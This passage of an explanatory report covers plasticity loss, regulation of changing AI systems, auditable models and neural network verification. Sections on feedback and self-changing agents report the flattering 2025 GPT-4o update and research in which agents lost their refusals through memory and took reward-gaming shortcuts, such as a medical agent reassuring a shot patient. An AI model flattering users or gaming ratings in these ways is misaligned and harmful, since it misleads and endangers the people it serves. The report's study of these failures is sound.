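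*Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks* (Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues, 2026) later compared this with resetting individual weights. Resetting weights worked better in small networks and in networks with layer normalisation, a standard component of language models.

### Do larger networks avoid the problem?

Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic study of large language models too expensive. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested eight smaller models, with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens of English, then Chinese, and so on through eight languages, then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, they trained a copy on Vietnamese and measured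 how quickly it learned.

Practice in other languages initially made the larger models better at learning Vietnamese. Eventually every model became worse at it. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models, but only after the seventh in a model with 83 million parameters. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues summarised the delay as

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. A model ten times as large lasts about 6.7 times as long. For a model with one billion parameters, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This is close to an earlier finding that models of that size became harder to adapt after more than 2 trillion tokens.

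The result suggests that size delays the loss without preventing it, but the effect was small enough for differences between languages to obscure it. The formula is also based on small models. For a model with 100 billion parameters, over 300 times the size of the largest one tested, it gives about 81 trillion tokens. An operator who makes occasional small updates to a model that large probably has more reason to worry about forgetting than about this loss.

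Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, argue that experiments exaggerate the loss of plasticity by changing tasks abruptly. When they blended each task into the next, for example by slowly raising the share of examples from the new task, networks lost much less plasticity. Their explanation is that a small change in the task moves the best parameter values only slightly, so gradient descent can follow them. An abrupt change may leave the network stuck with a poor solution.

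Gradual change does not fully solve the problem. The simulated robot failed on a floor that never changed, and three of the language models lost plasticity even when all eight languages were mixed throughout. Mixing did delay the loss in one of these models, which began to learn Vietnamese less well than at the start after 475 billion tokens instead of 320 billion. Developers who can choose how to introduce new data therefore have a reason to do so gradually, but they would have to keep old data and wait longer for a repair to take full effect.

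No simple internal measurement gives reliable warning of plasticity loss. Of the three models that researchers examined closely in the multilingual study, the one with 12 million parameters lost the most plasticity, but its share of inactive units did not rise after the fifth cycle. *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (2026) describes a network that kept its plasticity with 48.6% of its last hidden layer inactive. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, by Prakash, He and colleagues, proposes another cause, which is that the error stops curving in most directions when a new task begins, leaving gradient descent with little guidance. For now, the most direct test is to train a copy of the system on something new and see how well it learns.

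### How feedback from users can mislead

What a system learns from its users depends on what they reward. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016, after users got it to post racist messages. Feedback from well-meaning users can also cause harm, because they may approve of answers that do not serve them well.

Suppose a company scores each answer from 0 to 1 for quality and for user approval, and trains its model to maximise a weighted average of the two. An honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of 30%, the honest answer has the higher average, 0.71 to 0.69. A modest increase in that weight to 40% puts the flattering answer ahead, 0.72 to 0.68, and training then pushes the model towards flattery in every similar conversation.

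### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI had a problem of this kind in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be dangerous for people who had mental health problems or relied on the model emotionally. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million.

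OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each, it trained the model further with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and included more recent data.

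Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company did not establish how much each change contributed. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before its release, the update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard test sets, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured flattery. It also passed the safety tests that could block a release, which mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. A small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but this trial could hardly have revealed the problem, because it relied on much the same evidence of approval that had helped to cause it.

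Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The company chose to rely on the favourable figures instead, which it later called the wrong decision. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who pointed out that the company's specification for its models has a section against sycophancy.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

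OpenAI could reverse the update this quickly because it still had the earlier version and controlled every copy in use. It promised to add tests for flattery, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good, and to announce even small updates. These measures slow continued learning because each release needs more testing and human judgement.

### Agents that change themselves

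An agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks, can also change without a developer preparing each update. It may train on examples it generated, store lessons from earlier tasks, write new tools or reorganise its workflow. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether these changes make agents less safe, an effect they call "misevolution".

In one experiment, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B solved software problems for three rounds and wrote down the strategies that worked. In another, a program spent 20 rounds improving an agent's workflow, the sequence of steps in which it writes code. The researchers then asked both agents to write harmful software. The last column of the table shows the effect of a simple remedy, adding an instruction to treat memories only as references or to consider safety when combining answers.

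| | Before | After | With added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refused harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: refused harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The improved workflow, which looked harmless, produced three answers to each request and chose the best. When the request was harmful, it tended to choose the most detailed answer, which was often the most dangerous.

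The memory result shows that a system's behaviour can change greatly while its parameters stay the same. People who check the stored notes may see nothing wrong, because the notes are about solving ordinary software problems. The experiment compared an agent with notes to one without, so the longer prompt, as well as the notes' content, may have contributed to the decline.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from its memories. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which an agent's past experience favoured a shortcut, such as offering refunds because customers who received them gave high ratings. In one case, a medical agent reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the harmful shortcut in over 60% of cases and never did so without the memories. The cases were designed to mislead, so the percentage is not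 an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use.

In a separate simulation, the memories built up naturally over 100 conversations with customers. The agent's behaviour stayed stable for about 50 rounds, then suddenly deteriorated after it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. A monthly check could easily miss a change this abrupt.

By contrast, models that trained on their own examples gradually became less safe, even though the examples contained nothing explicitly harmful. Further safety training raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

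The tool experiments measured weaknesses rather than a decline over time. On average, agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of tests in which they could create a tool and reuse it in a riskier situation. When Shao and colleagues offered them useful software with hidden malicious code, the best model refused it only 7.3% of the time. Asking the model to check for safety first raised the refusal rate to 69%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Still, developers cannot assume that an agent's safety tests remain valid once it starts changing itself.

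### Why a changing system is hard to approve

Regulators normally approve a particular version of a product based on tests of that version. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* points out that an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from the version the regulator reviewed. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) adds that users may change their behaviour in response to the system, in ways that pre-release tests cannot fully anticipate.

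Testing every new version takes many fresh cases. Under the rule of three, 3,000 cases without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below one in 1,000. If each version needs that many, a system that changes every week would need 156,000 cases a year, and 200 hospitals that each adapted it to their own patients would need over 31 million. A runtime gate can avoid some of this testing, but no such gate exists for most medical decisions.

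### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers obtain approval for certain changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes the current version of this system. A manufacturer may submit a plan together with its application for the device. The plan has three parts:

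1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance that the changed device must achieve.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change.
3. The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol reduces the risks.

According to FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of an agency webinar, a manufacturer with an approved plan can document a change and introduce it without another application if the change is listed in the plan, follows the protocol and meets the performance criteria. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to assess the change under the ordinary rules, which usually require a new application.

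According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the plan can cover both automatic and manual updates, and changes for a single hospital or patient as well as for all users. But the FDA recommends including only a "limited number" of changes (FDA Law Blog, 2025). *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* emphasises that a plan does not give general permission for a system to learn by itself or for the manufacturer to introduce new uses. A manufacturer might therefore plan to retrain a program for a new type of scanner, but not to make it detect a second disease.

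One manufacturer used such a plan to update Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a serious lung-scarring disease. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the retrained version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and correctly ruling it out. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing, and the manufacturer had to check that the new version was not inferior to the previous one for particular groups of patients.

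The fixed targets matter because small losses can accumulate. If a plan let each version be one percentage point less accurate than the one before, ten updates could lower accuracy by ten points without breaking the rule. Fibresolve's fixed targets prevent this for patients overall, but results for each group are compared with the previous version's, so losses could still accumulate within a group.

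In practice, medical AI still changes in controlled steps. In November 2024, an FDA official said the agency had not authorised any adaptive AI device, although it had approved change control plans, according to Healthcare Dive. By June 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on supervising medical AI that is unrelated to the robot safeguard of the same name. Manufacturers generally lock these devices after approval. Locking a device prevents harmful learning, but its accuracy can still fall as patients and equipment change, and manufacturers do not have to report a gradual decline to the FDA's database.

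### European rules and aviation

The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception for planned changes. After any "substantial modification", the provider of a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a change does not count as substantial if the provider defined it in advance and documented it in the original assessment. However, the Act does not specify how detailed that documentation must be, and the concept of a substantial modification has no direct equivalent in EU medical device rules.

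Article 15 of the Act also deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. If a program sends inspectors mostly to one district, they will find more violations there, and a program that learns from their reports will send even more inspectors. Providers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type.

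Aviation authorities have taken a stricter approach. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that developers freeze before approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed, from "learning" systems, which change in operation. According to *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), aviation guidance also places learned components behind an independent monitor and keeps a person involved. These documents are guidance and plans, not yet a complete set of certification rules.

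When a component is frozen, every aircraft uses the version that the authorities examined, and investigators can reproduce its behaviour after an accident. Developers can still retrain it on the ground and submit the new version for approval. In the meantime, every aircraft keeps any known weakness.

### Does approval delay repairs too much?

Manufacturers complain that they have to wait too long to improve their products. Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, write that approval of AI devices sometimes takes more than a year and that manufacturers have to submit repeated requests as they update their software. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a society of surgeons, warns that such delays could keep improvements from patients. Both recommend change control plans as a solution.

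These plans work best for routine improvements, such as retraining on more data of a familiar kind. They help less with brittleness, because many failures are of kinds nobody predicted. If a repair needs a new type of input or a different test, it probably falls outside the plan, and the manufacturer has to apply again.

The main argument for review is that an update may do more harm than the fault it repairs. Suppose a repair would prevent ten missed diagnoses a month, so delaying it for a 12-month review would result in 120 missed diagnoses. Suppose also that one update in ten has a hidden fault that causes 100 missed diagnoses a month, and that a review would always find it. If hospitals would notice the fault after a month, skipping the review would cause an average of ten missed diagnoses per update, far fewer than waiting. If they would take a year to notice it, the average would be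 120, the same as waiting for the review.

The case for faster approval is therefore strongest where operators can detect a bad update quickly and reverse it. OpenAI needed about three days to recognise a fault that many of its users could see. A hospital might need much longer to notice that a program has begun to miss a few more tumours, because the hospital often learns of a missed tumour only when the patient returns with symptoms.

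## How much performance is lost by using only auditable models?

Finding a hidden fault before release reduces the harm it does, and reviewers can find faults more easily when they can inspect how an algorithm decides. "Auditable" can mean traceable, so that a person can follow each decision from input to output, or provable, so that someone can prove that a property holds for every possible input. One such property is that more missed payments never lower an applicant's estimated credit risk. A three-line points table is both traceable and provable. A sum of 1,000 decision trees can be provable, because developers can force every tree to respect the property, but it has too many trees for a person to follow. Large neural networks are currently neither traceable nor provable, although researchers can prove some properties of small ones.

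The cost of allowing only auditable algorithms is

cost = best performance without the restriction − best performance with it

If the best model of any kind is 90% accurate and the best auditable one is 88% accurate, using only auditable models loses two percentage points of accuracy. A comparison overstates this loss if the auditable model is badly built and understates it if the model it is compared with is weak.

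### Rule lists, scoring systems and additive models

A rule list is a short series of if-then statements. The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. A program called CORELS found this list by minimising

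share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point.

A scoring system adds up a few whole-number points. In *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) trained one on records from Broward County, Florida, to estimate the probability that a defendant will face a new charge within two years that leads to a conviction.

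| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 31 or under at the current charge | 1 |
| Four or more earlier misdemeanour charges | 1 |
| Any charge in the last three years | 1 |

The probability is 1 / (1 + exp(2 − score)), which gives 12%, 27%, 50% and 73% for scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. A 28-year-old with two earlier misdemeanour charges, one of them last year, scores 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, for an estimate of 50%. A 32-year-old with the same record would score 1, for an estimate of 27%. Anyone can check this arithmetic and object to the age limit. Choosing good point values is harder than applying them. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) points out that simply rounding the weights of an ordinary formula can make the probabilities unreliable.

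An additive model replaces fixed points with a curve for each feature and adds up the values:

score = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

A person can plot every curve in an additive model. In the credit model from *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021), one curve depends on a risk rating from an outside source. A rating below 64 adds 1.80 to the applicant's risk score, one from 64 to 70 adds 1.02, and one of 81 or more subtracts 1.09. The explainable boosting machine, a widely used additive model, learns such curves from data and can include a few that depend on two features together.

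### Rudin's case that the cost is often close to zero

Rudin argues that accuracy and interpretability don't necessarily conflict. Her claim is strongest for tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or income, where she says simple models often do about as well as "black boxes" (models that are too complicated to understand or that their owners keep secret).

Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports that rule lists from CORELS were 66.5% accurate on average on the Broward data, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. Staff are also more likely to make a mistake on a long form. If they mistype each of 130 entries 1% of the time, 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

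This comparison shows that courts gained no accuracy from the secrecy of COMPAS, but it does not measure the performance loss as defined above, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and a modern learned model might beat both. Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison between the best readable and best black-box models, using AUROC to measure how well each separated people who reoffended from those who did not. For two-year predictions, the two differed by 0.3 to 1.7 points in Broward (1,956 records) and by 0.7 to 0.9 points in Kentucky (about 250,000 records). The best readable models were mostly additive models with many curves. Short scoring systems did somewhat worse in Kentucky, so the loss depends on how simple a model has to be.

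Chen and colleagues found a similar result with about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit. Their additive model was 73.8% accurate, compared with 73.2% for XGBoost, a popular program that adds up the predictions of many decision trees, and 73.1% for the best neural network. These differences are too small to show that any of the three is better. Some of this accuracy came from careful data preparation. Dividing each number into meaningful ranges improved every type of model, and XGBoost was only 70.9% accurate on the raw numbers.

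Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect such results. A limited amount of noisy data usually cannot identify one best model, because many different models fit it almost equally well. The larger and more varied this set of models is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. It is therefore plausible, but not guaranteed, that choosing a simple model will lose little performance. The argument is most convincing where even the best models make many errors, as in predicting crime, and least convincing where a complicated model gets nearly everything right.

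Equally accurate models can disagree about individuals. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes a method for studying this, which finds the best scoring system in which every adverse factor raises the predicted risk, then searches for others that are nearly as accurate. A prisoner whom one of these systems would rate low-risk and another high-risk has reason to ask why the authorities chose the less favourable one, even though both are easy to read.

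Rudin admits that readable models also take expert knowledge and difficult computations to build, but she considers this effort small compared with the harm from a flawed decision about someone's freedom or health. In her experience, the effort can also improve accuracy. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data, while understanding the results and correcting the data brought much larger gains.

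### Images, sound and language

The argument that auditable models perform nearly as well as other models depends on each column of the data being meaningful by itself. A single pixel is not, nor is a single air-pressure measurement in a sound recording. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, a linear formula applied to the pixels classifies about 40% of images correctly, while the best neural networks exceed 99%, a gap of about 60 points. Even the linear formula is hard to follow, because it has thousands of weights. For open-ended language tasks, no rule list or scoring system comes close to a modern chatbot, so a company that insisted on full traceability could not offer such a chatbot.

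Rudin agrees that neural networks have brought major gains in vision, but she argues that they can be made partly interpretable without losing accuracy. Her example is a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training pictures. It might identify a sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of known sparrows. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they are based on. But an ordinary network still computes the resemblance, so a person can see which parts matched but can't trace why the network rated them as similar. The matches are useful evidence for a reviewer, but they fall short of traceability as defined here.

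### Have newer models for tables widened the gap?

Rudin's evidence predates tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks trained in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. Such a model reads the labelled rows of a new table and predicts the missing labels without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that these models have overtaken boosted trees, the family that includes XGBoost, on standard collections of small and medium-sized tables.

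One measure of the gap is a method's improvability, the percentage by which the best method for each table has a lower error than that method. In *TabArena* (2025), a comparison on 51 tables, the leading method had an improvability of 6.4% and the best linear model 30.6%. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the former leader's improvability had risen to 15.1% by October 2026 because other methods had improved. It also gives results for a larger collection of 142 tables.

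| Method | Improvability, classification | Improvability, predicting numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model | 9.7% | 3.5% |
| LightGBM, a boosted-tree program | 21.6% | 7.9% |
| Best linear model | 31.0% | 24.5% |

Suppose LightGBM misclassifies 20% of the cases in some table. Based on the classification averages, Kumo-Tabular would then misclassify about 17% and the linear model about 23%. A developer limited to linear models would lose about five or six percentage points of accuracy compared with Kumo-Tabular.

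Other readable models can outperform linear ones, however. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting numbers, explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for short mathematical formulas did best, while linear models were near the bottom. For classification, the differences were small. Methods designed to produce especially simple models took much longer to train. The study included no black boxes, so it helps in choosing a readable model but doesn't measure how much performance is lost by using one instead of a black box.

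*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found almost no loss in performance when it compared an explainable boosting machine, an auditable additive model, with nine alternatives, including two tabular foundation models. The additive model scored 0.8430, where 1 is perfect, and the best alternative, a foundation model called TabICL, scored 0.8440. The additive model took 0.1 seconds to assess 88,413 people, while TabICL took over 19 minutes on a graphics processor. The study attributes the high accuracy of some published models to leakage, meaning that their inputs revealed the answer.

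Both foundation models in that study are older than the current leaders, so newer ones might do better. But not every table leaves room for improvement. *Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) tested four datasets and found that foundation models typically gained less than one point over boosted trees. On most tables, a good additive model probably scores between zero and a few points lower than a black box. The gap has probably grown since 2025, because the black boxes have improved faster. A developer can measure it on a particular table by training both kinds of model, and Rudin proposes requiring companies that sell black boxes to publish such comparisons.

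Some researchers try to make the foundation models themselves easier to inspect. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) changes a model's last step so that each prediction is a weighted average of the answers in the training rows. A loan officer could see which past applicants determined a decision. The modified models performed about as well as ordinary ones on 55 datasets. As with the bird pictures, the earlier steps that measure how similar cases are remain opaque.

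### Does auditing make a system less brittle?

Auditing can expose a shortcut before it harms anyone. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model, which produced readable rules, learned the rule that asthma lowered the risk. The data showed this pattern because hospitals had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them, so sending them home would have been dangerous. The team rejected a more accurate neural network because it might contain similar patterns that nobody could see. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues showed that an additive model displays the asthma effect as a separate term, which doctors can remove.

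Reviewers can also find a shortcut without a traceable model, by using explanations of a network's output. Rudin describes a network for chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable" printed on some images, which indicated the type of equipment. She says that an explanation of the network's output would have revealed this. The National Academies committee describes explanations as "data debuggers", though it warns that using them takes a lot of human work. Explanations also only approximate the model. If an explanation matches a model's behaviour in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the reviewer doesn't know which cases those are.

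Readable models are still vulnerable to distribution shift. Wang and colleagues trained models on data from Broward County and tested them in Kentucky. For two-year predictions of any new offence, the readable models lost between 4.6 and 12.0 points of AUROC compared with models trained in Kentucky, and the black boxes lost between 5.1 and 8.6. One likely reason is that reoffending peaked at ages 18 to 29 in Broward but in the early to mid-thirties in Kentucky. The Broward scoring table adds a point for being 31 or under, so anyone who knew about the age difference could see that the table might not suit Kentucky. The scoring table trained on Kentucky data uses only prior arrests, not age. Readability made the failure easier to diagnose, but fixing it still required local data and a new model.

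People may also overlook errors in plain view. In experiments that Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021, people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some participants saw the model's features and weights, while others saw only its predictions. Those who saw the workings of a model with two features were better at guessing what it would predict. But participants who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, such as overpricing an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the additional information overloaded them. A trained auditor with plenty of time might do better than these participants, but a judge or nurse using a readable model during a busy day may not.

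### Using an opaque prediction within limits

Developers can sometimes keep most of the benefit of a black-box model by letting an algorithm with provable guarantees use the model's predictions within limits. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys this approach and illustrates it with the standard ski rental problem. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100, and does not know how many days the season will last. A skier who knew the length of the season would buy on the first day if it lasted 100 days or more and otherwise rent throughout.

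Without a prediction, the best fixed rule is to rent for 99 days and buy at the start of day 100. In the worst case, the season ends that day and the skier has paid 199 instead of 100, about twice the optimum. A skier who completely trusts a learned system's prediction of the season's length buys at once if it predicts a long season and never buys if it predicts a short one. If the skier buys at once and the season lasts one day, the cost is 100 times the optimum.

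The safer rule uses a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller value means more trust in the prediction. If the prediction is at least 100 days, the skier buys on day 100λ. Otherwise the skier waits until day 100/λ to buy. With λ = 0.5, the two buying days are 50 and 200.

| Prediction | Actual season | Skier pays | Optimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, so buy on day 50 | 100 days or more | 49 + 100 = 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
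| Long, so buy on day 50 | 50 days | 49 + 100 = 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| Short, so buy on day 200 | 60 days | 60 | 60 | 1.00 |
| Short, so buy on day 200 | 200 days or more | 199 + 100 = 299 | 100 | 2.99 |
| None, so buy on day 100 | 100 days or more | 99 + 100 = 199 | 100 | 1.99 |

At λ = 0.5, the skier pays at most 1.5 times the optimum if the prediction is right and at most 3 times if it is wrong, compared with at most 2 times without a prediction. In general, the limits are 1 + λ for a correct prediction (consistency) and 1 + 1/λ for any prediction (robustness), so λ = 0.1 gives 1.1 and 11. For high purchase prices, no fixed rule can improve one limit without worsening the other. Judged by these limits alone, using the prediction at λ = 0.5 is better than ignoring it only if the prediction is right more than two-thirds of the time, since 1.5 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/3 = 2.

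The proof holds for any predictor, so developers can replace the learned system without redoing the proof, as with a runtime gate. But the limit on the loss depends on the rule. If the skier instead tossed a coin between trusting the prediction completely and ignoring it, the loss would have no limit. After a wrong prediction of a short season, the skier would never buy half the time, and the cost would keep growing with the length of the season.

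Zhao and colleagues describe similar algorithms for scheduling jobs and for deciding what a computer should keep in fast memory. Each algorithm needs a measurable quantity to minimize and its own proof. A language model can supply the prediction, but only if someone first turns its answer into a defined quantity, such as a number of days. The guarantees also usually leave out the computation needed to make the prediction. A limit of three times the optimum may be acceptable for ski rental or computer memory, but it offers little protection where a single wrong decision can kill someone.

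## How much computation does it cost to make a neural network auditable?

Simple models fall far short on some kinds of data, such as photographs, speech and open-ended language, so an auditable system for these needs an auditable neural network. Proving something about a network requires a search through many cases and often special training that lowers accuracy. To make a network's decisions traceable, developers can train an unusual kind that people can read, or use people and programs to interpret an ordinary one.

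### Proof by splitting cases

A formal proof starts with a property, which consists of a set of inputs and a condition that the output must meet for all of them. For an image classifier, the set might contain every picture that differs from one photograph of a stop sign by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels in each colour value. The condition is that the output is still "stop sign". Testing cannot cover this set, because even a picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and five possible levels for each give 5³⁰⁷² pictures.

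A verifier, the program that searches for the proof, calculates with ranges of values instead of single inputs. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two units a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and the output a + b. The developer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the verifier adds the two ranges and finds that the output lies between 0 and 2, which is too wide to prove the limit. Adding the ranges assumes that both units can reach 1 at once, but a is positive only when x is positive, and b only when x is negative.

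The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, then b is 0 and the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, then a is 0 and the output is −x, which is also at most 1. The property holds in both cases, so the proof is complete.

Each further split can double the number of cases. If the signs of n units' inputs are uncertain, there may be 2ⁿ cases, which is 1,024 for 10 units and about a billion for 30. In practice, verifiers avoid most of this work. Many units' inputs keep the same sign over the whole input set, and verifiers use a method called branch and bound, which splits a case only until its range is narrow enough.

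No known method avoids the doubling for every network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems that encode logical formulas as networks. Proving the property then means proving that no combination of true and false values satisfies the formula. A fast method for all networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT, a logic problem for which nobody has a fast general method. But problems are usually easier than the worst case. Four of the 13 competing tools solved all 100 test problems, some with as many as 100 variables, or about 10³⁰ combinations.

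### A collision-avoidance table and its replacement

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, is the classic example of how much computation verification takes. An early version stored its decisions in a table of about two gigabytes. For each combination of distance, direction and speed on a grid, the table held a score for each of five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn. An auditor could look up any entry, and a computer could check a rule against the whole table just by reading it.

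The two-gigabyte table was large for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate it. Each has about 13,000 parameters. At four bytes per parameter, all 45 take up about 2.3 megabytes, several hundred times less than the table. However, nobody can check a rule by reading these parameters.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published a verifier that could prove properties of these networks, such as that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Each network has 300 units, so a search without shortcuts could involve 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. The verifier took between seconds and days for each property, and some runs never finished.

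The same problems are now easy to solve. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within the limit of 116 seconds each, so the full set takes at most six hours. The fastest tools often needed only about two seconds. Part of the improvement comes from faster hardware. The property held in 139 cases, and in the other 47 the tools found an input that violates it. After finding such an input, a developer usually has to retrain the network and repeat the proofs, whereas a bad entry in a table can be corrected directly.

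The networks therefore used much less memory than the table but, at first, took much more computation to check. The proofs also cover only the advice given at a single moment. Proving that two aircraft stay apart as they follow successive pieces of advice is harder, because the proof must also account for how the aircraft move.

### How large a network can tools verify?

The table shows results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on five groups of networks from the 2026 competition. "Refuted" means the tool found an input that violates the property.

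| Networks | Parameters in each | Proved | Refuted | Not settled in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifier for 200 kinds of object | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The difficulty of a proof depends on more than the network's size. The tool settled every problem on the largest network, VGG-16, but failed on many for the small transformers, whose internal calculations are harder to bound. The problems and time limits also differed. The VGG-16 problems ranged from changing a single pixel to changing the whole picture, and the tool had about 20 minutes for each, compared with 100 seconds for each transformer problem. The designers had removed easy problems from some groups,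 so the results do not show how often the tool would succeed on typical pictures.

The largest current language models are transformers with trillions of parameters. A model with one trillion parameters is about 7,000 times the size of VGG-16. The National Academies committee concluded that developers cannot scale up existing methods to give meaningful guarantees for such models. Zheng and colleagues largely agreed in 2026 and recommend proving properties of smaller components and of the interfaces between them.

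A small network can sometimes serve as such a component. One group of problems in the competition concerned filters with about 4,000 parameters that detect, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The tools had to prove or refute that a filter still recognises a sentence after any change within a certain range. The two best tools settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and refuting 662. But the filter receives each sentence as a list of numbers from a much larger language model, and the proofs do not cover that model.

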